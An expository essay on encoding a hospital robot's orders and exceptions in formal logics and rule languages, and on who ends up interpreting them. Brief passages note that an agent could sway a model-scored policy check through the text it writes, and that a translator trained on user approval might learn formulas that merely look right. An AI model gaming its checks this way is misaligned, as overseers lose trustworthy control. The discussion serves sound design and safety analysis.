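This replaces a judge's view of a careful driver with a program that gives the same answer every time, but it still requires many choices. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that how testers describe a situation in numbers can affect the results, and that the effect depends on the type of situation, the driver model and the criteria for passing.

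In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the legal duty to take "reasonable care". They note that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because it can't stop surrounding cars from hitting it. Drivers therefore have to make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. The researchers turn such assumptions into a mathematical model, which they call "an interpretation" of the duty of care. The term is accurate because proving that a car follows the model doesn't establish that a court would consider the model's assumptions reasonable.

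### Policy conditions that call a model

Some policy languages for AI agents now have built-in support for undefined predicates. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that when an agent makes a request, a Dogwood rule can call a service that scores a piece of text for things such as harmful content or signs of an attack on the agent.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that wants to reject any customer dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. AWS's translator turns this into a rule of the following form, here with shortened names:

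```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"file_dispute", resource)
when {
  SensitiveInformation(["SSN"], [context.input.description])
    .maxConfidenceScore() >= 0.2
};
```

The service reads the description and returns a confidence score, and the rule blocks the filing if the score is 0.2 or higher. The bank's sentence didn't include a threshold, so the translator used the default for this check.

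This lets a rule cover things that no comparison of numbers or names could detect. With a suitable model, the hospital could write a rule that lets an agent postpone a delivery only if a nurse's message gives a "reasonable" explanation. But what counts as reasonable would then depend on the model. An analysis program could prove that the rule blocks every score above the threshold, but it couldn't determine which messages will get such a score. The agent can't switch the check off, but if it writes the text that the service reads, its wording may change the result.

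The translator sets aside some vague sentences, such as a policy document's instruction to "exercise sound professional judgment", because they don't describe a condition on any particular action. AWS recommends putting such requirements in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. Leaving the sentence out is better than producing a valid rule that enforces something else, although the agent's own model then has to interpret the standard. The word "recently" is easier to fix. AWS says that it "has no translation" and advises policy authors to write a period such as "within the past 30 minutes".

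### When a known threshold is better

The thirty-minute limit is arbitrary, since an approval doesn't become much less trustworthy between the 29th minute and the 31st. But a supervisor who knows the limit can renew an approval before it expires, and an agent's developer can test what happens on each side of it. If a model decided what counts as "recent", neither could be sure in advance whether an approval would qualify. This is a practical concern because the models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about whether a response complied with a vaguely worded rule.

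Kaplow's analysis suggests when choosing a number is worth the effort. Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to decide their content beforehand, but they take less work to apply. A rule is therefore more attractive when the same situation comes up often. A hospital robot may make dozens of similar deliveries a day, which makes a fixed time limit worth working out. A standard is more suitable for a fire or a flooded corridor, which may happen once in several years and differently each time.

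Machines also weaken one reason for keeping laws vague. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are imprecise partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records the speeds and distances around it. Better records make an exact limit easier to enforce, but they don't solve the problem Hart raised, that people may not have decided what they want in a case they never imagined.

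People can also exploit a threshold that everyone knows. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, warns that cars that follow rules too strictly may disrupt traffic and that aggressive drivers may take advantage of them. It suggests that the car industry may ask for a legal "reasonable AV [autonomous vehicle] standard" that allows some flexibility.

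For the hospital, a 20-minute limit would probably work better than asking a model to judge every delivery. If the robot expects to miss the limit, it could call a nurse, explain about the emergency bed, and let the nurse decide whether the delay is acceptable.

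## Defaults and unstated exceptions

The robot, Rover, can call a nurse about a late delivery because it has time to wait for an answer. But suppose a fire breaks out in the corridor where Rover is, and the nearest way out is through the ward. Nobody has given permission, so under G (`ward` → `ok`) Rover has to stay in the corridor, where it may block people trying to escape. The hospital worker approved this formula, and none of its terms is vague, but she almost certainly didn't want this result. People seldom mean "stay out of the ward" to apply whatever happens. They leave the exceptions unsaid because a porter would know them.

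### The qualification problem

An engineer could make the fire an exception by writing G (`ward` → (`ok` ∨ `fire`)). She would then need to add exceptions for a flood, a gas leak, a patient who has collapsed just inside the door, and so on.

The conditions under which an order should not be followed are as hard to list as the conditions under which an action succeeds. John McCarthy called the latter difficulty the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However many such conditions a rule includes, someone can think of another.

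John McCarthy illustrated the problem of unstated exceptions with a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. After the poser of the puzzle rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

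McCarthy's remedy was to say that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He called this circumscription. It lets a program assume that no sea monster will stop the boat unless the known facts imply that there is one.

### Why classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion

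Classical logic doesn't allow this kind of conjecture because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A proof remains valid when premises are added because the ones it relies on are still there.

Let `order` mean that the ward order is in force, and `stay_out` that Rover must stay out of the ward. We can derive `stay_out` from `order` and `order` → `stay_out`. If we add the premise `fire`, the same proof still works, so Rover must stay out despite the fire. If we also add `fire` → ¬`stay_out`, we can derive both `stay_out` and ¬`stay_out`. In classical logic, anything follows from this contradiction.

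The engineer can avoid the contradiction by writing the exception into the rule:

(`order` ∧ ¬`fire`) → `stay_out`.

But this rule has the same weakness as the ACE sentence "If no nurse consents", because it applies only once Rover has established that there is no fire. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* gives the example of German football organisers, who could never schedule a winter game if they first had to prove that it wouldn't snow.

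Classical logic is adequate when the exceptions are few and the robot can sense each of them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates a rule for a care robot that a user has asked to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it should open them anyway. The translation consists of three ordinary "if … then" statements, one for each case.

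The phrase "in which case" is necessary because "unless" alone doesn't specify what happens when the exception holds. Troquard and colleagues point out that someone can say "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" and add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely from Rome. Similarly, "stay out unless there is a fire" doesn't require Rover to enter the ward during a fire.

### Default logic

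Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which a program can draw conclusions that later observations may overturn. Its rules, called defaults, have three parts: a prerequisite that the program must already believe, one or more justifications that must be consistent with its beliefs, and a conclusion. The ward order could be the default

`order` : ¬`ok`, ¬`fire` / `stay_out`.

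Rover must stay out if the order is in force and nothing Rover believes implies that a nurse has given permission or that there is a fire.

An extension is a set of beliefs that a program can reach by applying defaults until no more apply. Antoniou gives a step-by-step way to compute one. If the only known fact is `order`, it goes as follows:

1. Start with the belief `order`.
2. Check the default. The prerequisite `order` is among the beliefs, and neither `ok` nor `fire` is, so the default applies.
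3. Add `stay_out` to the beliefs, and put `ok` and `fire` on a separate list of statements that must not become beliefs later.
4. Check that no other default applies and that no belief is on the list. Both are true, so the extension consists of `order`, `stay_out` and whatever follows from them in classical logic.

If the alarm system now reports a fire, Rover starts again from `order` and `fire`. The default fails at the second step, so the extension no longer contains `stay_out`. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion without causing a contradiction.

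The engineer can also keep the exceptions separate from the default. She writes `order` : `stay_out` / `stay_out`, which means that Rover must stay out if that is consistent with everything else it believes. She then adds `fire` → ¬`stay_out` as a fact. She can later add an exception for floods by writing one new line, without changing the default.

### Two defaults, two outcomes

Suppose the hospital's safety office has its own default. When the alarm sounds, robots normally leave by the nearest exit, even through a closed area. For Rover the nearest exit is through the ward, so the two defaults are

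`order` : `stay_out` / `stay_out`

`alarm` : ¬`stay_out` / ¬`stay_out`.

If the order is in force and the alarm sounds, Rover can apply either default. Whichever it applies first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which it must stay out and one in which it need not. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) discusses the same pattern using a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't. Each extension is an acceptable set of beliefs, and the logic provides no way to choose between them. A cautious program could accept only what is true in every extension, but it would then reach no conclusion about whether Rover must stay out of the ward.

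Reiter and Criscuolo repair such conflicts by writing the exception into one of the defaults. If the engineer changes the first default to `order` : `stay_out` ∧ ¬`alarm` / `stay_out`, the alarm blocks it, and only the extension without `stay_out` remains. She has to notice the conflict and decide which default should take precedence. Another drawback is that defaults of this form sometimes have no extension.

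Default logic can also yield a single outcome that is wrong. Antoniou describes a robot with two arms, each assumed usable unless it is broken. The robot learns that one arm is broken, but not which one. Under Reiter's logic, the robot concludes that both arms are usable, because it cannot prove that either particular arm is broken. In the hospital, if Rover learned that there was a fire in either the north or the south corridor, it could conclude by the same reasoning that both were safe. A later variant, constrained default logic, requires all the assumptions to be consistent with one another, so it gives two extensions here, each with one safe corridor.

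### Priorities between rules

Defeasible logic, developed by Donald Nute and others, lets the engineer rank rules instead of rewriting them. In a common version, a conclusion holds if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it loses to a higher-ranked rule on its side. The ward order might need three rules:

- R1: if `order`, then `stay_out`
- R2: if `alarm`, then ¬`stay_out`
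- R3: if `fire_in_ward`, then `stay_out`

The engineer ranks R2 above R1 and R3 above R2. If a fire in the corridor sets off the alarm, R2 overrides R1 and Rover may use the ward. If the fire is in the ward, R3 overrides R2 and Rover stays out. If she forgets to rank R1 and R2, neither rule's conclusion follows when both apply.

A language model can also apply nested exceptions, but its answers may change without warning. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft-certification law. When asked the other seven questions ten more times each, it got all 70 attempts wrong. A more detailed prompt reduced its wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the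 original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

The three work for Aethis, whose formal rule engine made no errors in the test, as expected, because it executed the same written rules that defined the correct answers. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the lasting concern is the silent change, which a hospital would want to know about before relying on a model to apply its ward rules.

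### Exceptions in Catala

Legislators usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes in a different article. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that keeps this order, so that a lawyer can compare each paragraph of a statute with the code beneath it. In one example, a US tax rule lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the programmer writes the second limit as an `exception` to the first.

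A ward rule in this style might be:

```
definition minutes_allowed equals 0

exception definition minutes_allowed
  under condition nurse_consents consequence equals 60

exception definition minutes_allowed
  under condition corridor_on_fire consequence equals 2
```

The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's value, and if none does, it uses the general rule. If a nurse has consented and the corridor is on fire, both exceptions apply and neither outranks the other, so the program stops with an error. The engineer can prevent this by labelling the consent exception and making the fire exception an exception to it.

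When rules conflict in a way that would give two outcomes in default logic, Catala stops without producing a result. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a programmer's mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. Stopping is sensible for a tax calculation, because an official can look at the case the next day, but it would leave Rover standing in a burning corridor.

Language models can already write much of the code. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger had GPT-4.1 translate French tax law into Catala, and 88.8 percent of the results were syntactically valid. That figure does not measure how often the code had the right exceptions.

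### Rulebooks

Self-driving cars sometimes have no option that obeys every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) ranks the rules so that the car breaks the least important ones first. In one example, a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle crosses a double line because avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane.

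In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events. Zero means the car obeyed the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations. Course *x* is at least as good as course *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

For Rover in the burning corridor, the comparison might look like this, with the most important rule on the left:

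| Plan | Seconds blocking people's escape | Seconds in the ward without permission | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the corridor | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Cross the ward to the exit | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Shelter in the ward | 0 | 600 | 15 |

Crossing the ward is the best plan. It violates the ward rule more than waiting does, but it obeys the higher-ranked rule about blocking people. It is also better than sheltering because it violates the ward rule for less time. The formula G (`ward` → `ok`) doesn't distinguish crossing from sheltering, because both violate it.

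On an ordinary day, Rover would take a detour that made it five minutes late rather than cross the ward. It would also take a five-hour detour, because no amount of lateness outweighs even one second in the ward. A hospital that found this absurd would have to give the two rules equal rank and combine them into a weighted score, or write a separate rule for severe delays.

How violations are scored also affects the result. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalized 19 driving rules in *ScenicRules* and found that some could reasonably be measured in more than one way. If the score for driving too close to other vehicles counts only the worst moment of the journey, a car will prefer many small violations to one large one, but if the score is the total over the journey, the car may prefer the one large violation.

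Designers can leave some rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls such rules incomparable. If two plans differ only on incomparable rules, the rulebook may not determine which is better, so the choice has to be made another way. Ranking every rule avoids this but can force contentious choices. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and it hits the obstacle because collisions that would be its fault rank as worse than others.

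### Exceptions that nobody listed

All these formalisms let an engineer add a known exception without rewriting the rest of the order, and anyone can inspect the rankings. None of them supplies exceptions that no one at the hospital has thought of.

Suppose a gas cylinder leaks in the corridor, and no rule mentions leaks. In default logic, nothing blocks the ward default, so Rover must stay out. The defeasible rules and the Catala program give the same result. McCarthy acknowledged this limit in circumscription, which is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He thought it worked as a rule of inference in puzzles, but only as a rule of conjecture in real life.

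A rulebook does somewhat better, because its top rule concerns people's escape rather than fires. If Rover can predict that it will block people fleeing the leak, the ranking already covers the case. But the rulebook gives no weight to dangers that no rule measures, such as the danger to a patient who might follow Rover out through an open door.

The engineer could add a general exception for any `emergency`. A person or a model would then have to decide what counts as an emergency, which is the problem of vague terms again.

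### Obeying, asking or departing

A robot that meets an unforeseen case can follow the order literally, stop and ask, or depart from the order. Its designers have to choose among these policies in advance, and each can be wrong:

| Policy | What it costs when it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Obey literally | Harm that the order's author would have wanted to prevent, such as people trapped behind Rover |
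| Stop and ask | Delay, and harm while Rover waits if nobody answers or the place where it stops is dangerous |
| Depart from the order | The harm that the order was meant to prevent, such as an infection carried into the ward, and less reason for staff to rely on later orders |

One advantage of literal obedience is that staff can predict it. Like Cedar's default denial, it is usually safe when the request is for a refund, but a robot in an escape route may have no harmless way to refuse. Censi and colleagues do not classify any outcome as infeasible, because a car must still take one of its options even when all of them are terrible.

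The better choice depends on the size of each mistake as well as its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the worker would want an exception, *L* the cost of obeying when she would, and *D* the cost of departing when she wouldn't. Obeying has an expected cost of *pL* and departing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, so departing is better when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If patients in the ward have weak immune systems and the only risk in waiting is a late sample, *D* might be 99 times *L*. Rover should then enter only if it is more than 99 percent sure that the worker would agree. If people are trapped inside, *L* might be 99 times *D*, and Rover would need to be only just over 1 percent sure. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would find real ones hard to estimate. Antoniou calls this no-risk reasoning, in which people assume something because the opposite mistake could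 be a disaster. His example is that courts presume the accused innocent.

Asking is better than either if someone who knows the answer is available and the delay would do less harm than the expected mistake. These conditions probably hold when a trolley blocks the corridor, but they don't when the corridor is on fire.

Letting a system depart from its rules also raises a question of responsibility. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which represents Britain's Highway Code in a controlled language called Logical English, notes that human drivers can decide whether breaking a rule is worth the risk of an accident or a fine. An automated vehicle may weigh the same factors, but it has no driver responsible for the decision. People could also exploit a robot that departs from its rules too readily, for instance by setting off an alarm to get it into a ward it was told not to enter.

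A hospital can use different policies for different cases. Rover could depart from the ward order only when the building's own alarm system reports a fire, ask about anything else that seems wrong, and stay out if nobody answers. When a nurse does answer, an engineer can add the new exception as a single line, with a rank, so that Rover doesn't have to ask about the same case again.

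## Whether interpretive discretion is removed or moved

When an engineer adds an exception for gas leaks, Rover no longer has to work out what the ward order means during a leak, because the engineer has already done so. A sceptic could say that every method for giving exact orders likewise only moves interpretive discretion from the machine to other people.

### Who decides what the delivery order means

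The hospital order is a good test of this claim: "Take the two samples to the lab, and stay out of the ward unless a nurse says it is fine." Suppose the worker gives it in ordinary English. A language model, following a prompt from the robot's supplier, rewrites it in a restricted language, and a program compiles the result into LTL using ready-made patterns. The worker checks the name of the lab and judges one example about the ward. A planner then works out the route.

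| Choice of meaning | Who makes it | When | Can the worker see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "take" implies a deadline | The engineer who chose LTL | Before installation | No |
| Whether "unless" also excuses the delivery | The grammar designer | When designing the language | Only if she knows the rule |
| Whether permission has to come eventually | The pattern author | When writing the catalogue | Only if her example covers a day without permission |
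| Whether the samples must stay in the lab | The pattern author | When writing the catalogue | No |
| Whether an unclear order leads to a question or a guess | The prompt writer | When setting up the translator | No |
| Which lab she means | The translator, then the worker | When she gives the order | Yes, by name |
| How long permission lasts | The translator, then the worker | When she gives the order | Partly, through one example |
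| Where the ward begins | The engineer who drew the map | At installation | No |
| Who counts as a nurse, and what counts as permission | The sensor builder | At installation | No |
| Whether a fire suspends the order | The engineer who ranked the rules | When writing the rules | No |

The worker makes the final decision about the lab and has some say in how long permission lasts. Other people settled the remaining eight points before she spoke. A porter would have settled most of the ten points himself, on the spot.

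The robot has less discretion than the porter. Once the sensors have set `ok` and `ward` to true or false, what happens either satisfies the formula or violates it. The planner still chooses between one trip and two, but both satisfy the formula, so the choice doesn't involve deciding what the formula means.

With ACE, the language's designers would settle more of these choices through their published rules. If the worker wrote the LTL herself, she would decide whether permission must eventually come and how long it lasts, but engineers would still decide where the ward begins.

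### One speed limit and 52 programs

A speed limit seems to leave much less to interpretation than the hospital order. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, and they all used the same speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the same speed limits along its route.

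The researchers told one group to implement the "letter of the law" and another to implement its "intent". They gave the third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and a spoken briefing on it.

The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets, or about one every eight seconds, while the "intent" group issued one. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

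The researchers' instructions account for part of the gap between 498 and one, so the gap doesn't measure only the programmers' own discretion. But even under the "letter" of the law, the programmers had to decide whether each reading from a speeding car was an offence or the whole stretch of readings was. A police officer with a speed gun hardly faces this question, because she doesn't record a driver's speed continuously. Automation therefore created a new choice as well as moving old ones. Similarly, expressing the hospital worker's order in LTL requires someone to decide whether permission lasts for more than a moment.

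The third group matters most for anyone who hopes a careful specification will settle such questions, but neither Beyer nor Ars Technica gives its ticket count. Their accounts of the experiment show that programmers fill gaps in very different ways but leave open how much a good specification narrows the differences.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other agreed on condition that she could build in a back door for herself.

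### Separate coders and the same statute

Programmers might disagree about a law because they lack legal training. In late 2020, a research team working with Australia's national science agency tried a similar exercise with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in a version of defeasible logic with added operators for obligations and permissions.

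In the first week, the three coders worked alone on the exceptions that allow copyrighted material to be used for purposes such as study and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the key terms for a different set of sections, then encoded those sections separately. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of coders by dividing the number of terms or rules the two shared by the average number they had written. They then standardized the format of names, corrected faulty rules and measured agreement again.

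| Average agreement between two coders | Week 1, no discussion | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.0% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement about meaning. The comparison matched text, so it counted "if A or B, then C" as different from the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although the two versions are equivalent. The effect of the meeting is also uncertain, because there were only three coders and the sections differed each week.

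Some differences, however, concerned the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose and another separated the two, as an Australian court has done. One coder also encoded matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, but didn't make considering them obligatory. People who share a vocabulary can evidently still combine its terms differently. The hospital could give every engineer the same four propositions and still get ¬`ward` W `ok` from one and G (`ward` → `ok`) from another.

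Adding a legal expert may not prevent errors either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to build an advice tool from an excerpt of US bankruptcy law listing debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including child support, some student loans and debts for fraud. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine consisted of one or two computer scientists.

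The excerpt's exception for student loans that would cause "undue hardship" is vague, and US courts apply two different tests for it. But the courts agree that the excerpt requires each debt to be considered separately. Only two of the fifteen tools, one from the six mixed teams and one from the other nine, gave correct and complete advice about the three kinds of debt. One pair of computer scientists concluded that, under the text, a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan, although they thought this seemed wrong.

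The participants were students or recent graduates, and each team had at most five hours, so a professional team might do much better. Still, none of the teams recognised the errors in its tool, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing. The faults in the tools were mostly mistakes rather than permissible interpretations of the law, but the effect on a user is similar, because the tool applies a programmer's reading of the law instead of the law itself.

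### Errors in the reference answers

Professional writers of formal specifications can also choose the wrong meaning. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model's translation counts as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference.

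The researchers had three AI systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, translate the descriptions and attempt the proofs. When a proof was impossible, the system had to explain whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were defensible. The audit found 80 flawed references, about half of the total. Of these, 48 involved Lean coding errors, such as "P and Q" where the description meant "if P, then Q". Another 21 were based on misreadings of the English. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

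Thirteen more tasks had a sound reference but allowed other defensible readings, most often because the English didn't specify how to handle unusual inputs. The person who wrote the reference had chosen one reading, and the benchmark marked the others wrong. A translator's score on such a task measures whether it made the same choice as that person, not whether it understood the English.

Asking for more readings narrowed this gap only slightly. The researchers asked Claude to list every admissible reading for each task on which its translations had not matched the reference. This raised the number of tasks it matched in at least one run from 61 to 65, out of the 80 with sound references.

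### The case for choosing early and in public

These studies support the sceptic. With an exact language, people still have to make the choices, and they may disagree with one another, misread the order or fail to notice that they are choosing.

But it matters who makes a choice, when, and whether others can find out. If ten porters interpret "fine" in ten ways over a month, there may be no record of what they decided. If a pattern author chooses weak until, an engineer can read the formula, a nurse can object before the robot enters the ward, and staff on every shift can learn the same rule and plan around it, even if they dislike it.

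In the audit of CLEVER, for example, outsiders could show exactly where a formula departed from the English because the specifications had been published. CLEVER's developers could then concede the point and correct the benchmark, and they are including the corrections in its next release. This kind of audit would not have been possible if the 161 interpretations had gone unrecorded.

The speed-limit researchers similarly wanted an organisation to set standards for automated enforcement, Robohub reports, and wanted the code to be open to examination. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because details that seem minor can require a decision by someone with the authority to make rules. In the hospital, the head of the ward should probably decide how long permission lasts, rather than the robot's supplier.

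Making the choice early can spread a mistake more widely, though. A porter who misunderstands "fine" spoils one delivery, while a faulty pattern affects every robot that uses it until someone corrects it. Australia's Robodebt system, which Escher and colleagues discuss, charged welfare recipients with false debts based on inaccurate assessments of their eligibility. Because it applied its method consistently, it repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

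Making these choices in advance also leaves less room for mercy. Hartzog told Ars Technica that the law normally allows discretion after the fact, whereas designers of automated enforcement have to predict the circumstances. A hospital can keep some of that discretion by letting a nurse override the robot and recording each override. If she overrides the same rule every week, the engineer has good reason to change it.

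### When the choice is hidden or keeps changing

The argument for early choices assumes that people can find them. Anyone willing to read ACE's interpretation rules can do so, but an unpublished prompt isn't available to read. Suppose the supplier's prompt tells the translator to pick the nearest matching place whenever a name is ambiguous. The supplier has then made the choice between the two labs early and for everyone, but the worker can't contest a rule she has never seen. If she doesn't notice the lab's name at confirmation, her samples go to the lab picked under that rule.

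Government software has contained such rules. Escher and colleagues cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term found in none of the relevant laws. Such errors are hard to challenge, because the software is often closed to inspection and the people it affects may not know what the law requires. Companies can also make choices openly without anyone examining them. At the conference where the speed-limit researchers presented their work, the legal scholar Harry Surden said that the tax program TurboTax involves many judgments about tax law, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

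Publishing the prompt would help, but less than publishing a grammar, because the model still has to interpret the prompt. For example, the instruction "Ask if the order is unclear" leaves the model to decide what is unclear.

People also can't rely on an interpretive choice that changes without notice, as a language model's may after an update. Switching to another model could shift interpretations in a consistent direction. In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues examined cases where a translation and the reference were both defensible but not equivalent. With the simplest prompt, Claude's translation was stricter than the reference in 15 cases and looser in one, while GPT-5.4's was stricter in four and looser in 12. They attribute this partly to each system's style of writing specifications. If the same tendencies applied to robots, a hospital's safety rules might become looser when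 it changed models, even though nobody had decided to relax them.

More detailed instructions also failed to make Claude choose the same readings as the person who wrote the reference, though they helped it avoid errors. With added guidelines and worked examples, Claude produced 157 defensible translations, up from 147, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56.

A hospital can keep a change of model from affecting its standing rules by translating each rule into a formula once, having someone check the formula, and storing it instead of the English. Each one-off order needs a new translation, so the hospital should keep using the same version of the model. Before an update, it could run a few hundred old orders through both versions and have a solver list the pairs of formulas that aren't equivalent. Someone would still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

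Visibility also helps little if nobody who looks can recognise a mistake. The worker can inspect ¬`ward` W `ok`, but people often misjudge formulas, and the bankruptcy teams missed errors in tools they had built themselves. The hospital needs at least one reviewer who can read the formula and knows how the ward works, or two people who together test the robot's behaviour on concrete cases.

### Translators and models of the speaker

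Another reason some alignment researchers favoured explicit orders is that a machine could follow them without modelling the people who give them. A fixed grammar makes this possible. ACE's designers had to consider what writers usually mean, but the parser contains only the rules they chose.

A language-model translator draws on much more than a grammar does, because it has learned from human text how people talk and what they tend to want. It can therefore interpret "go on, then" from a nurse as probably granting permission. This knowledge amounts to a model of people, though perhaps a shallow one, and it is much of the reason the worker can speak ordinary English. A behaviorist genie is a proposed AI that models minds only in permitted, simple ways, so replacing the grammar with a translator brings back some of the modeling that the genie is supposed to avoid.

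According to Arbital, the designers of such a genie might need, among other things, a reliable way to detect when the AI is modelling a human, even indirectly by modelling something that humans partly affect. An AI that interprets spoken orders would trigger such detection constantly.

Designers could instead separate the translator from the executor, the program that carries out the order. The translator would use knowledge about people to write the formula. The executor would receive the formula and a map, but never the English. A reactive-synthesis program already works this way. Its only information about nurses is what the formula assumes, for instance that they will give permission again and again (G F `ok`). This model of human behaviour is too crude to be useful for manipulating anyone.

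How much this separation helps depends on the danger. It helps against manipulation by the executor, which can't exploit people's psychology without information about it. The translator has some of that information, but it can act only through the formula and its messages to the user. A fixed catalogue of patterns limits the formula. The messages are harder to limit, which is another reason to have a program with fixed rules write the back-translation.

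The separation also preserves part of the advantage that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in AI systems that haven't learned what people approve of. If reviewers like a route that the executor planned from a formula, the executor can't have designed it to please them. But if developers train the translator on which translations users accept, it may learn to produce formulas that look right, whether or not they are. Training it on reference formulas avoids that incentive, although the CLEVER audit suggests that someone should check the references first.

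Separation makes no difference to the risk of mindcrime (wronging a sentient simulation of a person), because the wrong is the same whichever program runs the simulation. A translator of delivery orders has no obvious need to model a person in such detail, so this concern applies mainly to far more capable systems.

The benefits shrink if the executor is also a language model, as in coding agents that write software from their own specifications. Such an executor has learned from human text too, and it may fill a gap in the specification by guessing what the user wants. A planner or synthesis program is the sensible executor for this purpose because it can't make such guesses.

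Even then, the two programs may undo the separation by working together. Suppose the executor reports that an order is unrealizable, and the translator keeps rewriting the formula until a controller exists. The pair is then using the translator's knowledge of people to search for an order that the robot can carry out and the worker will accept. Arbital mentions a similar problem, in which a restricted AI might cause models of humans to appear outside itself. The hospital can avoid the loop by sending every unrealizable order back to the worker, who then decides which part to give up.
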